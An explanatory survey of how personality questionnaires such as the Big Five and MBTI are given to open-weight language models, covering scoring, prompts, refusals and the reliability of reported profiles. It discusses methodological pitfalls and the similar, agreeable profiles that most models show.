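# Default personality profiles of open-weight language models: how they are measured, how they differ, and what they mean

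## What a default personality profile is

A default personality profile is the set of trait scores that a language model gets on a personality questionnaire when nobody has told it to play a character. Psychologists wrote these questionnaires for people. A researcher shows the model a series of statements, such as "Am the life of the party", and asks how accurately each one describes it. The researcher then combines the answers into one score for each trait, such as extraversion or agreeableness. Researchers have published such profiles since 2022, and many report that each model has its own. They disagree about whether a language model can have a personality. The scores are easy to obtain, but understanding them takes some vocabulary from both machine learning and psychology.

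### The models

A language model predicts text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any passage it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product, as Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022), in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, explain:

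P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

When a model "answers" a questionnaire statement, it is only producing a probable continuation of a passage that includes the statement.

A base model has had no training beyond this prediction task. If it is given a question, it may answer or it may add three more questions, since both are plausible continuations. When Karra and colleagues gave the base model GPT-2 the statement "I don't talk a lot", one of its continuations was a sentence about being an introvert, with no rating. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further on examples of instructions with good replies, and often on human judgements of its own replies, until it behaves like an assistant. If it is asked for a number from 1 to 5, it will usually give one.

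The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the parameter values set during training. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, read its output probabilities, look at its internal activations or train it further. Llama, Mistral and Gemma are well-known open-weight families. Other models, such as GPT-4, run only on their owner's servers, and outsiders see little more than the output text.

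Temperature controls how randomly the next token is chosen. The model gives each candidate token i a raw score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to exp(zᵢ/T), where T is the temperature. A low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high T spreads it more evenly. At T = 0, the software always takes the highest-scoring token. In *Who is GPT-3?*, Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 how old it was. At temperature 0 it answered 33. At temperature 1, a hundred requests produced ages from 13 to 75, with a mean of about 26.

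### Traits and the tests for them

*An English list of trait words* uses the psychologist Roberts's definition of traits as fairly enduring patterns of thought, feeling and behaviour that show in how someone tends to respond in given circumstances. *You never narc alone!* (2026) cites another definition, in which a trait is a lasting way in which one individual differs from another. So a trait has to last and has to distinguish individuals. A score doesn't measure a trait if it changes whenever somebody rewords the question, or if it is the same for everybody.

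Most academic work uses the Big Five:

- Openness: imagination, curiosity, wide interests.
- Conscientiousness: being organised, thorough and reliable.
- Extraversion: being talkative, energetic and assertive.
- Agreeableness: sympathy, kindness, affection.
- Neuroticism: being tense, moody and anxious.

Psychologists derived this list from data rather than from a theory of the mind. They collected people's ratings of themselves and others on many specific traits and ran a factor analysis, a statistical procedure that finds which ratings rise and fall together. Talkative people are usually assertive too, so the two traits fall under one factor, although some assertive people are quiet. Sanjay Srivastava, who gives this example in his University of Oregon guide to measuring the Big Five, describes the five as a taxonomy and warns that even a thorough trait profile describes only part of a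 personality. The original ratings all came from humans, mostly Americans and Western Europeans. A closely related model, the HEXACO, has a sixth trait, honesty-humility.

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) instead sorts people by four either-or preferences: extraversion or introversion (E/I), sensing or intuition (S/N), thinking or feeling (T/F), and judging or perceiving (J/P). One letter from each pair gives one of 16 types, such as INTJ. The test is popular with schools and employers but not with most academic psychologists. *The Prevalence of Pseudoscientific Ideas and Neuromyths Among Sports Coaches* lists some reasons, including that the test rests on a typology by Carl Jung that psychologists discarded long ago. The either-or format is also a problem because introversion is a matter of degree. A cut through the middle puts two nearly identical people in different types, and a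 small change of mood can move someone across the line. In one experiment cited by *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models*, only 47% of participants got the same four letters again after five weeks. The MBTI also does not measure neuroticism. According to earlier research summarised in *Healthy Lifestyle Behavior, Goal Setting, and Personality among Older Adults*, its scales correlate with the other four Big Five traits, but none correlates with neuroticism.

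The cutoff causes the same problem for models. In *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, Pan and Zeng (2023) gave the MBTI to Baichuan-13B, an open-weight Chinese model, which scored 11 for judging and 11 for perceiving. Because the scoring had to produce one letter or the other, Baichuan-13B was classified as an INFP. Pan and Zeng concede that the test is not rigorous but defend it as a rough indicator. Enough studies of models use it that its types regularly appear alongside Big Five scores.

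The Dark Triad is a set of three traits that the Big Five capture only indirectly: Machiavellianism (calculated manipulation of others), narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Tests such as the 27-item Short Dark Triad measure how strongly ordinary people show each trait and do not diagnose anyone. These tests also appeal to people who test AI models.

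### From answers to scores

An item is one statement or question in a questionnaire. The International Personality Item Pool, or IPIP, is a public-domain collection of items that many studies of models draw on. Its 50-item Big Five questionnaire asks people to rate each statement on a five-point scale from "Very Inaccurate" to "Very Accurate". Two of the ten extraversion items show the two ways of keying:

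- "Am the life of the party" is forward-keyed. Agreement raises the extraversion score, so "Very Accurate" counts 5 and "Very Inaccurate" counts 1.
- "Don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed. Agreement lowers the score, so "Very Accurate" counts 1 and "Very Inaccurate" counts 5.

Someone who rates the first statement moderately accurate and the second moderately inaccurate scores 4 on both. Under the IPIP scoring rules, a trait's score is the sum of its item scores. Studies of models more often use the average, which keeps the score between 1 and 5, with 3 as the neutral point.

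Questionnaires differ in how they name and score the same traits. The IPIP questionnaire scores emotional stability, the reverse of neuroticism, so agreeing with "Get stressed out easily" lowers the score there but raises it in a test of neuroticism. A newer questionnaire, described on Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* page, uses the labels Negative Emotionality for neuroticism and Open-Mindedness for openness.

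Reverse-keyed items are there partly to keep people paying attention. They also limit what a careless respondent can score, but only on scales with equal numbers of regular and reverse-keyed items. A respondent who ticks "Very Accurate" fifty times without reading the items averages exactly 3.0 on extraversion, which has five of each kind. The other scales have unequal numbers, so by the IPIP key the same answers give 3.4 for agreeableness, 3.4 for conscientiousness, 3.8 for intellect/imagination (this questionnaire's version of openness) and 1.8 for emotional stability. These scores look like those of an imaginative and rather nervous person, but they contain no information about the respondent.

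A respondent who always picks the same extreme option can be detected from the spread of the scored answers, which are a mixture of 5s and 1s. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, therefore report both the average and the standard deviation across items for every trait. A respondent who really is extraverted agrees with the forward-keyed items and disagrees with the reverse-keyed ones, so the scores are close together.

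### Reliability and validity

Suppose a man who weighs 70 kilos steps on a bathroom scale ten times and it reads 75 each time. The scale is reliable because it gives the same result under the same conditions, but it is not valid because that result is not his weight. A worse scale, stuck at 75 whoever stands on it, would seem just as reliable if he were the only person using it. A measure does have to be reliable to be valid, since a scale whose readings vary by 20 kilos under the same conditions cannot validly measure anyone's weight.

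One kind of reliability is test-retest reliability, which means that the same respondent gets the same score on another occasion. Another is internal consistency, which means that answers to items written for the same trait agree with one another. The respondent with the fifty ticks has perfect test-retest reliability but very poor internal consistency, so getting the same profile from a repeated questionnaire doesn't show that the answers are internally consistent.

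Psychologists judge a test's validity by how its scores relate to other measures. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three checks. An extraversion score should agree with the extraversion score from a different test (convergent validity), be fairly unrelated to scores for other traits (discriminant validity), and relate to outside criteria as theory predicts (criterion validity). The paper also points out that a language model can answer questions about agreeableness consistently without having any tendency to behave agreeably in other tasks.

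### What "intrinsic" means here

In these studies, a model's default profile is the one it gets with no persona assigned. Some papers call it "intrinsic" or "inherent" personality. La Cava and Tagarelli (2024), who tested twelve open models in *Open Models, Closed Minds?*, use the more exact term "unconditioned" for the prompts that produce it. In their unconditioned prompt, they introduce a personality assessment, list the answer options and ask for the one that "aligns best with your personality". In their persona prompts, they add a description before this text, starting with a statement that the model is a human of a particular type. Serapio-García and colleagues' scores are not default profiles, because they put one of 50 short biographies before every item, with details such as a liking for remodelling homes, to get the variation between answers that their statistics required.

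The word "intrinsic" describes this test condition and is not evidence of what lies inside the model. A prompt without a persona still shapes the continuation. Karra and colleagues tested GPT-2 under two conditions, assigning no persona in either. They first let it write freely, had a second model rate the text for the Big Five traits, and compared the ratings with those of a sample of web text similar to GPT-2's training data. The ratings were nearly identical, with gaps of 0.025 to 0.102 on a distance measure where 0 means no difference. When they prompted GPT-2 with questionnaire items instead, the gaps grew to between 0.139 and 0.630.

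Karra and colleagues concluded that the questionnaire brings out traits that random text hides. But a model that continues "I don't talk a lot" will tend to write about not talking a lot, whatever its traits. Both explanations fit the experiment's results.

They also doubted that anyone could properly evaluate the intrinsic personality of an instruction-tuned model, since developers can train such a model to show any personality they want. Later researchers tested these models anyway, and all twelve of La Cava and Tagarelli's models are tuned for instructions or chat. Such a model's default profile includes whatever character its developers trained into it, on purpose or not.

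### How the practice began

Three papers from 2022 set the pattern for later studies. In April, Karra and colleagues used 50 IPIP-style statements as openings for free text and had a second model score the results. In June, Jiang and colleagues used multiple-choice items. In September, Miotto and colleagues gave GPT-3 the 60 HEXACO items one at a time, asking each 100 times at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0. GPT-3's averages ran from 3.05 for emotionality to 3.75 for honesty-humility. Five of the six fell within the range of four human samples, and extraversion, at 3.51, was just above the highest human figure of 3.49. However, the correlations between GPT-3's traits only partly matched those in humans, an early sign that a model with human-like averages may not have a human-like trait structure.

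In the later, expanded version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues gave 120 items to six models. The base model BART scored 3.00 for openness with a standard deviation of 2.00, the largest possible on a five-point scale. A deviation that large requires half the scored answers to be 1 and the other half 5, so the score of 3.00 doesn't indicate a moderate character. The fifty ticks would produce the same split on a balanced scale. Jiang and colleagues concluded that two instruction-tuned models, Alpaca and GPT-3.5, were as consistent as people. Their figures support this for Alpaca, whose deviations of 0.87 to 1.08 are close to the human average of about 1, but not for GPT-3.5, whose deviations of 1.22 to 1.76 are no better than those of some base models.

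Much of the early research focused on OpenAI's models. La Cava and Tagarelli's complaint in 2024 that researchers had neglected open models was a little unfair, since studies by Karra, by Jiang, and by Pan and Zeng had all included models that anyone could download, but nobody had yet surveyed them broadly. Open models are cheaper to test in bulk, and the tests can be repeated on the same model. A downloaded copy of Llama 2 is the same today as it was in 2023, whereas OpenAI has withdrawn the GPT-3 models used in the first studies, so nobody can rerun those tests. Researchers can also use an open model's probabilities instead of its written reply. Pan and Zeng compared the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A and B and recorded the more probable letter as its answer.

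## How a personality questionnaire is given to a language model

Pan and Zeng recorded whichever letter had the higher probability, which is one of several ways to get an answer from a model. Before this step, a researcher has to choose a questionnaire, write a prompt and decide whether to include the model's earlier answers. Afterwards, the researcher has to score the results and deal with items the model didn't answer. Researchers make different choices at each step, and these affect what the finished profile means.

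### Choosing the questionnaire

The common Big Five questionnaires range in length from 10 to 300 items. The BFI-10 has two items for each trait. The BFI-44 has 44 items, each of which completes the phrase "I see myself as someone who", for example with "is talkative", and 16 of them are reverse-keyed. The BFI-2 has 60 items, and half of the items for each trait are reverse-keyed. The IPIP-NEO-300 has 60 items for each trait, ten for each of six narrower traits, called facets.

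A short questionnaire takes fewer requests, but one odd answer changes its scores far more. If each item goes to the model 30 times, the BFI-10 takes 300 requests and the IPIP-NEO-300 takes 9,000. An answer that is off by two points moves a BFI-10 trait score by a full point and an IPIP-NEO-300 trait score by about 0.03. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave the BFI-10 and the BFI-44 to eight open models and ranked each model's five traits from highest to lowest. The two rankings agreed fairly well on average, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the same order), but for Qwen3-235B the correlation was only 0.21.

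The style of the items also matters. Serapio-García and colleagues made the IPIP-NEO-300 their main test and used the BFI-44 as a check because the IPIP items rely less on trait adjectives, which they expected to make the IPIP the more conservative test. A model can connect "talkative" with extraversion from the dictionary meaning alone, but connecting "prefer variety to routine" with openness takes a little more inference.

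Psychologists validated all of these questionnaires on people, and Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, ask whether they apply to language models. Some researchers rewrite the items. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, replaced "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects", and concede that their version can't have the same validity as the original. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 240 new rating statements about things models do, such as giving more background than the user asked for. Such items make more sense for a chatbot, but there are no human scores to compare the models' scores with.

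### Writing the prompt

An instruction-tuned model takes input in a fixed format, the chat template, which uses special markers to separate the system message, the user's message and the reply. The system message holds instructions for the whole conversation. Each model family has its own template, and a model may behave oddly if given input in another family's, so Song and colleagues, and La Cava and Tagarelli, used each model's own. Some templates insert a default system message when the researcher leaves that field blank, so a prompt that looks empty may already describe the model as a helpful assistant.

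The wording of the question varies widely, even among studies that assign no character. Song and colleagues asked how well the statements describe "your personality" in their BFI-10 prompt, but referred to characteristics that may or may not apply to "you" in their BFI-44 prompt. Contreras asked about "your typical behavior" for his own items. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, told the model in a system message to act as a respondent. Tosato and colleagues used an assistant persona as their baseline.

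A question about "your personality" presupposes that the model has one, while a question about "your typical behavior" calls for a description of conduct. An instruction to act as a respondent doesn't specify whether the respondent is a person. Such differences in wording can shift the scores, so two papers may report different default profiles for the same model only because their questions were worded differently.

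Small mistakes in a prompt are easy to miss unless researchers publish it in full. Song and colleagues kept the original BFI-44 instruction to "write a number next to each statement" but then demanded one of five exact phrases, such as "Agree a little", with nothing else. Contreras's BFI-44 prompt, as printed in his appendix, requests a whole number from 1 to 5 but doesn't define either end of the scale. Most models probably treat 5 as agreement because that is the usual convention.

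Researchers also choose the order of the options. A model may favour whichever option comes first, so Song and colleagues ran each item twice, once from strong agreement to strong disagreement and once in reverse, and averaged the results. Averaging cancels the preference but also hides it. A model that always picks the first option gets a 5 and a 1, which average to 3, the same score as a model that chose "Neither agree nor disagree" both times. Reporting the two runs separately would show the difference.

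### Separate conversations or one long one

Most researchers give the model each item in its own conversation, so that it can't see its previous answers. Serapio-García and colleagues point out that when items share a conversation, each answer depends on all the earlier ones, which makes the order of the items a source of error. La Cava and Tagarelli also used separate conversations because some of their models could only handle short texts.

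Tosato and colleagues gave open models the items of the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad one after another, keeping the earlier questions and answers in context, and repeated this in 250 random orders. People fill in questionnaires in much the same way, and researchers need some such design to find out whether order matters. But it complicates any claim about consistency, because a model that has just agreed that it is talkative may disagree with "tends to be quiet" simply because of its earlier answer. With separate conversations, any agreement between answers has to come from the model and the shared wording of the prompt.

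### Getting an answer

The simplest method is to let the model write a reply and have a program, the parser, find the rating in it. Contreras asked for a short structured record containing one number. If the parser couldn't find the record, it took the last whole number within the valid range, because models sometimes repeat the scale before they answer. That rule reads "On a scale of 1 to 5, I would say 4" correctly, but it would read "4 out of 5" as 5. Contreras had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, check every parse and correct the mistakes, and 99.96% of the 258,097 replies got a rating.

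Free text shows what the model would actually write, including refusals, but it makes the profile depend on details like the maximum length of a reply. Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, allowed 32 tokens, which a model could use up on an opening sentence about being an AI before it reaches a number. Contreras allowed 4,096 tokens for four reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

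Researchers can also prevent unusable replies. Software such as the Outlines library blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted answer. Meyer and colleagues used this constrained output for their 46 open models and a parser for their ten proprietary ones. Constrained output gives every item a number, but it hides refusals. If a model puts 97% of its probability on a sentence that declines to answer, the software picks a number from the remaining 3%, and the result looks like any other rating. Five of Meyer and colleagues' models gave the same number to all 300 items, and every answer was in a valid format.

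With an open model, a researcher can skip the reply altogether and read the probability of each option. If ℓₖ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token for option k, the share of option k among the permitted answers is

p(k) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The expected score is then

E = Σₖ k × p(k)

If a model assigns probabilities of .05, .10, .20, .40 and .25 to options 1 to 5, its expected score is .05 + .20 + .60 + 1.60 + 1.25 = 3.70. Constrained output at temperature 0 would give the most likely answer, 4. It would also give 4 for a model with a probability of .95 on that option, so the single answer doesn't show that the second model is much more settled. The expected score also loses information, because a model split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same expected score, 3, as a model that always answers 3. It is therefore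 best to keep the whole distribution.

The division in the first formula makes the five shares add up to 1 even if the five number tokens together had only 2% of the model's probability and the other 98% was on words like "As" or "I". Readers can't tell from the shares alone whether that total was 2% or 99%. Researchers who use this method should therefore report the total probability on the permitted options, which shows how likely the model was to answer in the required form.

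Worded answer options are harder to score from token probabilities than numbered ones. "Agree strongly" and "Agree a little" begin with the same word, so the probability of the first token can't distinguish them, and the researcher has to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in each phrase. In reasoning models, the probabilities also depend on the reasoning the model has just written, which may differ between runs.

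Where a service doesn't return probabilities, repeated sampling can approximate them. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), a study of attitudes rather than personality, used ten samples at temperature 1 for this purpose. Contreras used 30 samples for all his models and, for the seven that returned probabilities, compared the results with the expected score. The two methods correlated at .999, so the choice between them made almost no difference for those models.

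### Scoring a short scale

A researcher might give a model four extraversion items from the IPIP questionnaire, two positively keyed and two reverse-keyed, and record both its most likely answer and its expected (probability-weighted average) answer to each. On a five-point scale, a reverse-keyed answer x is scored as 6 − x.

| Item | Keying | Most likely answer | Scored | Expected answer | Scored |
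|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Am the life of the party | Forward | 4 | 4 | 3.70 | 3.70 |
| Start conversations | Forward | 4 | 4 | 4.10 | 4.10 |
| Don't talk a lot | Reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 2.30 | 6 − 2.30 = 3.70 |
| Keep in the background | Reverse | 3 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 2.90 | 6 − 2.90 = 3.10 |

The trait score is the average of the scored answers, which is 15 / 4 = 3.75 for the most likely answers and 14.60 / 4 = 3.65 for the expected ones. If the researcher forgot to reverse the last two items, the most likely answers would average 3.25, a plausible score, so nobody might notice the mistake. Reversing an item means subtracting the answer from 6, the sum of the two ends of the scale, 1 and 5. For the seven-point scale that La Cava and Tagarelli used for the MBTI, the number is 8.

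In the table, the forward items average 4.0 and the reverse items average 3.5 after reverse scoring, a difference that is lost in the trait score. Such a gap can be a sign that a model favours one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

### Temperature and repeats

At temperature 0, the same prompt should always produce the same answer, apart from small numerical differences between machines. This makes a study easy to repeat, but researchers learn nothing new by asking again unless they change something. Tosato and colleagues changed the order of the items. Contreras kept the prompt fixed and used temperature 1, so that the average of his samples would estimate the model's expected answer.

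| Study | How the model sees the items | Temperature | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and Tagarelli | Singly, in random order | 0.01 and 0.7 | 30 |
| Song and colleagues | Singly | 0 | Two option orders |
| Tosato and colleagues | In one conversation | 0 for most tests | 250 item orders |
| Contreras | Singly | 1 | 30 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Singly, in the main condition | 0 | None in the main condition |
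| Shao and colleagues | Singly | Each service's default | Five in each language |

The number of samples needed depends on how much the answers vary. The answers in the earlier example, with an expected score of 3.70, have a standard deviation of 1.1. The standard error of their mean is about 0.5 with five samples, 0.35 with ten and 0.2 with 30. Averaging over all the items for a trait reduces the error further, so five repeats may be enough for a long questionnaire but not for the BFI-10.

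Temperature can also change the result, especially for tests that sort respondents into types. When La Cava and Tagarelli raised it from 0.01 to 0.7, Falcon's results went from two MBTI types to twelve, while the Llama models stayed at one. Testing only at the lower temperature would have made Falcon's results look much more consistent than they are.

Repeating the questionnaire gives a better estimate of one model's answers, but thirty runs of Llama still count as one respondent. Contreras weighted his data so that each of his 25 models counted once, however many runs it had.

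### Refusals and unusable answers

Some models reply that they are an AI and have no personality, or return text that contains no rating. Tosato and colleagues discard the entire run if a single answer is invalid. This guarantees complete questionnaires but can waste a lot of data. If each item independently has a 1% chance of failing, about 64% of 44-item runs survive. At 5%, about 10% do. The surviving runs may also not be typical of the model, because they include only those in which it gave a valid rating for every item. The paper's appendix gives the number of invalid responses, so readers can judge how serious the problem is.

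Shao and colleagues treat non-answers as data. They gave nine models seven questionnaires in Chinese and English, and tried each item up to five times until it produced a usable answer. If it never did, they coded it as NA, a category that covers refusals, "not applicable" replies, empty returns and anything else they couldn't match to an option. The overall NA rate was about 13%. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest rate, at nearly 38%, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite had the lowest, at about 2%. On the IPIP extraversion items, the rate across all nine models was almost 25%. A classifier could identify which of the nine models had produced a pattern of NAs about 67–78% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Deleting the non-answers therefore discards information about the model, although it is hard to say what information, because NA covers several kinds of response.

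These rates depend on the retry rule. An item is marked NA only if the model refuses all five attempts, so a model with an 80% chance of refusing each attempt would have only about 33% (0.8⁵) of its items marked NA.

Contreras also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of his models had a refusal rate above 0.1%. He used different items and a different prompt, told the models in a system message that there are no correct or incorrect answers, and kept retrying after most failures. Either the prompt or the retries could explain much of the gap. It's hard to regard a refusal rate as a fixed property of DeepSeek-V3.2 when two studies from the same spring report such different rates.

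Researchers also have to decide how to score missing answers. Shao and colleagues average whatever valid items remain, even if there is only one, and never count an NA as zero. In the four-item example, a model that refused both reverse-keyed items would score 4.0 instead of 3.75, based only on forward-keyed items. Counting the refusals as zero would distort the score much more, giving 2.0, an introverted score, to a model that agreed with both of the extraverted statements it answered. Contreras decided before collecting any data to exclude any model that refused more than 40% of the items, but none did.

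### What open weights add

The most obvious benefit of open weights is that a researcher can see the probability the model assigns to each answer option, but only by running the model themselves or using a service that reveals these probabilities. Contreras had none for Gemma 3 27B, an open model, because he used it through Amazon's cloud platform.

A downloaded model also stays the same between tests. Shao and colleagues tried one prompt in April 2026 and a second in June, and they acknowledge that the differences in results may partly reflect changes to the deployed models in between. They could have ruled that out with a saved copy of the weights. Using a hosted version of an open model brings back some of this uncertainty. About 80% of Contreras's answers from DeepSeek R1 came from DeepSeek's own service and the rest from Microsoft's.

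The same model can give different answers depending on how it is run, because people often compress large models to use fewer bits for each parameter. Song and colleagues ran seven of their models at 16-bit precision but used an official 8-bit version of Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-235B also had the largest disagreement between its BFI-10 and BFI-44 rankings, but the study doesn't show that compression was the reason.

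The developers of many open models publish both the base and instruction-tuned versions, so researchers can give both the same questionnaire. Serapio-García and colleagues did this with three sizes of Llama 2. A base model has no training in conversation, so the prompt has to be a passage that a rating would naturally complete. Serapio-García and colleagues ended theirs with the response scale and a colon. If a researcher used a chat template for the tuned model and plain text for the base model, any difference in scores could come from the format instead of the training. Meyer and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models and list the absence of base models as a limitation.

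### What researchers need to report

For someone else to reproduce a profile, the researchers have to publish:

- the exact model version and numerical precision, and for a hosted model the service and the dates
- the questionnaire, its language, any changes to the items and the scoring key
- the complete prompt, including the system message, chat template, and wording and order of the options
- whether the model could see its earlier answers, and the order of the items if it could
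- the method of getting an answer, with the parser's rules or the total probability on the permitted options
- the temperature, the length limit, any reasoning mode, the number of repeats and what changed between them
- the number of unusable answers for each item, the rule for retries and the treatment of missing answers in the scores
- the answers to individual items, so that others can score them again

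## The profiles open models show

La Cava and Tagarelli made the first broad survey of open models' default profiles, released as a preprint in 2024 and published at the AAAI conference in 2025 with the same scores. They concluded that each of their twelve models has a distinct personality, but most of the twelve got the same personality type and differed mainly in degree. Researchers have since tested newer models with more questionnaires. They also usually find that the models' profiles have a similar shape, and the differences they report depend a good deal on the questionnaire.

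### Twelve models, mostly one type

The twelve models ranged in size from Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, to Mixtral, with 46.7 billion. The others were Llama 2 in two sizes, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma, Falcon, and four models that other developers made by training an existing model further: Vicuna, SOLAR, NeuralChat and Dolphin.

La Cava and Tagarelli gave each model two tests, 30 times at each temperature. For the MBTI they used 60 statements from the website 16Personalities, which also scored the answers. The official test would have been too expensive, at about $60 a time for around 20,000 runs. For the Big Five they used the BFI-44. They also asked each model to describe the 16 types and the five traits. The descriptions were fairly close in meaning to those written by experts, so the models may have been able to identify which trait a statement was about.

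At a temperature of 0.01, most of the models scored as ENFJ. This is one of the rarest types among people, and career guides associate it with teachers. Test-takers move toward ENFJ by agreeing, for example, that they are happier about helping others than about their own achievements and that they like a daily to-do list. A model trained as a helpful assistant would probably agree with both statements.

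Three models got a different type, and each was one letter away from ENFJ: Mixtral was INFJ, Mistral ESFJ and Vicuna ENTJ. Falcon alternated between two types. All twelve models came out as judging (J). A single letter may not mean much, as Baichuan-13B's tie showed.

At a temperature of 0.7, Falcon's results spread to twelve types, so its type on any run was largely a matter of chance. Vicuna's and SOLAR's results also spread, though less, and Mixtral changed to ENFJ about 30% of the time. The three Llama models, Gemma and Phi-3 remained ENFJs throughout. Type doesn't distinguish those five models from one another, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every model has a distinct personality.

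The Big Five scores support the claim better. At the low temperature, Llama 3 8B scored the maximum of 5 for conscientiousness. Llama 2 13B came close to 5 for agreeableness and extraversion. Llama 2 7B scored 4.7 for openness and Mistral 4.5. Neuroticism was low in every model except Dolphin, which scored 3.

Some of the other default scores can be calculated from a later part of the experiment. When La Cava and Tagarelli told Llama 3 8B to be neurotic, its neuroticism score rose by 233.3% to the maximum of 5, so its default score was 5 / 3.333 = 1.5. The same calculation gives a default openness score of 3.5 for Llama 3 8B and 4.4 for Llama 2 13B. Their conscientiousness scores were 5.0 and 4.0. The two models have the same MBTI type but differ by about a point on two of the five traits.

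Percentages can make small changes look large when the starting score is low. La Cava and Tagarelli report that raising the temperature increased Llama 3 8B's neuroticism by 27%. The starting score was 1.5, so the increase was only 0.4 points.

### "Closed-minded" models

To see whether a persona prompt could change a model's type, La Cava and Tagarelli repeated the test with a prompt for each of the 16 types. Accuracy is the share of runs in which the model tested as the assigned type, averaged over all 16. They called most of the models "closed-minded" because the models kept their own traits regardless of the prompt.

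Mistral was an ESFJ under all 16 personas, just as it was without one. Its accuracy was 0.062, which matches the 1/16 (0.0625) expected of a model that always gets the same type and so is right for only one persona. The reported standard deviation across the personas, 0.242, confirms this, because one result of 1 and fifteen of 0 have a standard deviation of √(1/16 × 15/16) = 0.242.

Three other models had the same accuracy for different reasons:

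- Vicuna always came out as an ENFJ, although its default type was ENTJ. The persona prompts did change its answers, but they changed them in the same way every time.
- Llama 2 7B was an ENFJ for nine of the personas. For the other seven it got different types, all of them wrong.
- Mixtral alternated between INFJ and ENFJ, so it was right about half the time for two of the personas. Its standard deviation was lower, at 0.166.

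Only Mistral fits the description of a model that keeps its default type. An accuracy of 0.062 shows that a model failed to play the personas, but not how it failed.

SOLAR was the best at playing personas, with an accuracy of 0.785, followed by Dolphin (0.654), NeuralChat (0.577) and Llama 3 8B (0.517). Size was a poor predictor of accuracy, since SOLAR outperformed Mixtral with less than a quarter of the parameters.

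On the Big Five, a persona prompt at the low temperature changed Mistral's and Mixtral's scores by 0.0% on all five traits. La Cava and Tagarelli take this as further evidence that the two models keep their own personality. But they put the personas in the system message, and the result would be the same if the chat template had dropped that message before it reached the model. Putting the persona in the user's message instead would be a simple way to check.

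### The shape most models share

The most common profile in these studies is high agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness with low neuroticism. Extraversion varies more but is usually moderate. The profile appears in models of different ages and from different developers.

The MBTI results for newer open models are similar. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026) tested six models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, each in its original version and three versions compressed to use fewer bits. Of the 24 results, 19 were ENFJ and five were ENTJ. Three of the six models switched between these types across versions, which again suggests that the thinking/feeling letter depends on small differences near a cutoff.

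Mistral-7B-v0.1 shows the same pattern on the Big Five, but its exact scores depend on the questionnaire. According to *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), it scored 97.5 out of 100 for openness on a 50-item IPIP questionnaire and 80.2 on a 120-item one. Agreeableness was 97.5 on the short questionnaire and 91.7 on the long one, conscientiousness was 95.0 and 86.5, extraversion was 75.0 and 70.8, and neuroticism was 20.0 and 24.0. If two models were tested on different questionnaires, a reader could easily mistake a gap like the 17 points in openness for a difference between the models.

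Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, compared questionnaires more systematically. They tested three small open models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, and two closed ones, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. They had GPT-4o reword every item because models may have seen the standard questionnaires during training. A second program checked whether each new version was close enough in meaning to the original, and the researchers revised those that weren't. They then gave each model five questionnaires 100 times, in random order and in batches of ten items.

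On the 60-item version of the IPIP-NEO, all five models had the usual profile, with agreeableness from 4.2 to 4.5, conscientiousness from 4.0 to 4.4, openness from 3.6 to 4.3 and neuroticism from 1.8 to 2.5. On the BFI-44, however, every model scored between 3.0 and 3.4 for neuroticism, at or above the midpoint. On the HEXACO, nearly all scores were between 3 and 4. The HEXACO defines some traits differently, which may explain part of the difference in its scores, but the BFI-44 and the IPIP-NEO are supposed to measure the same five traits.

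Llama 3 8B scored 3.4 for neuroticism on the BFI-44 in this study and 1.5 in La Cava and Tagarelli's. The gap is nearly half the length of the scale, although both studies tested the same model and started from the same questionnaire. The wording of the items, the prompt and the batches of ten all differed, so there is no way to tell which of them changed the score. Low neuroticism is a common result, but it isn't a fixed property of Llama 3 8B.

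In the study by Shao and colleagues, nine models each answered 157 items from seven questionnaires. These measure 20 dimensions, including the Big Five, moral values, attitudes to inequality and sadistic impulses. Only two of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, have open weights. The others are two versions each of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8. Averaged over the nine models, the scores furthest above the midpoint were for openness, emotional stability, conscientiousness, fairness, agreeableness and concern about harm. The lowest scores were for sadism, dominance, moral disengagement (finding excuses for wrongdoing) and opposition to equality.

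Shao and colleagues attribute this pattern to the training that turns models into safe and helpful assistants. A person trying to make a good impression would answer the same way, so the pattern alone can't show whether a model has these traits or has learned which answers people approve of.

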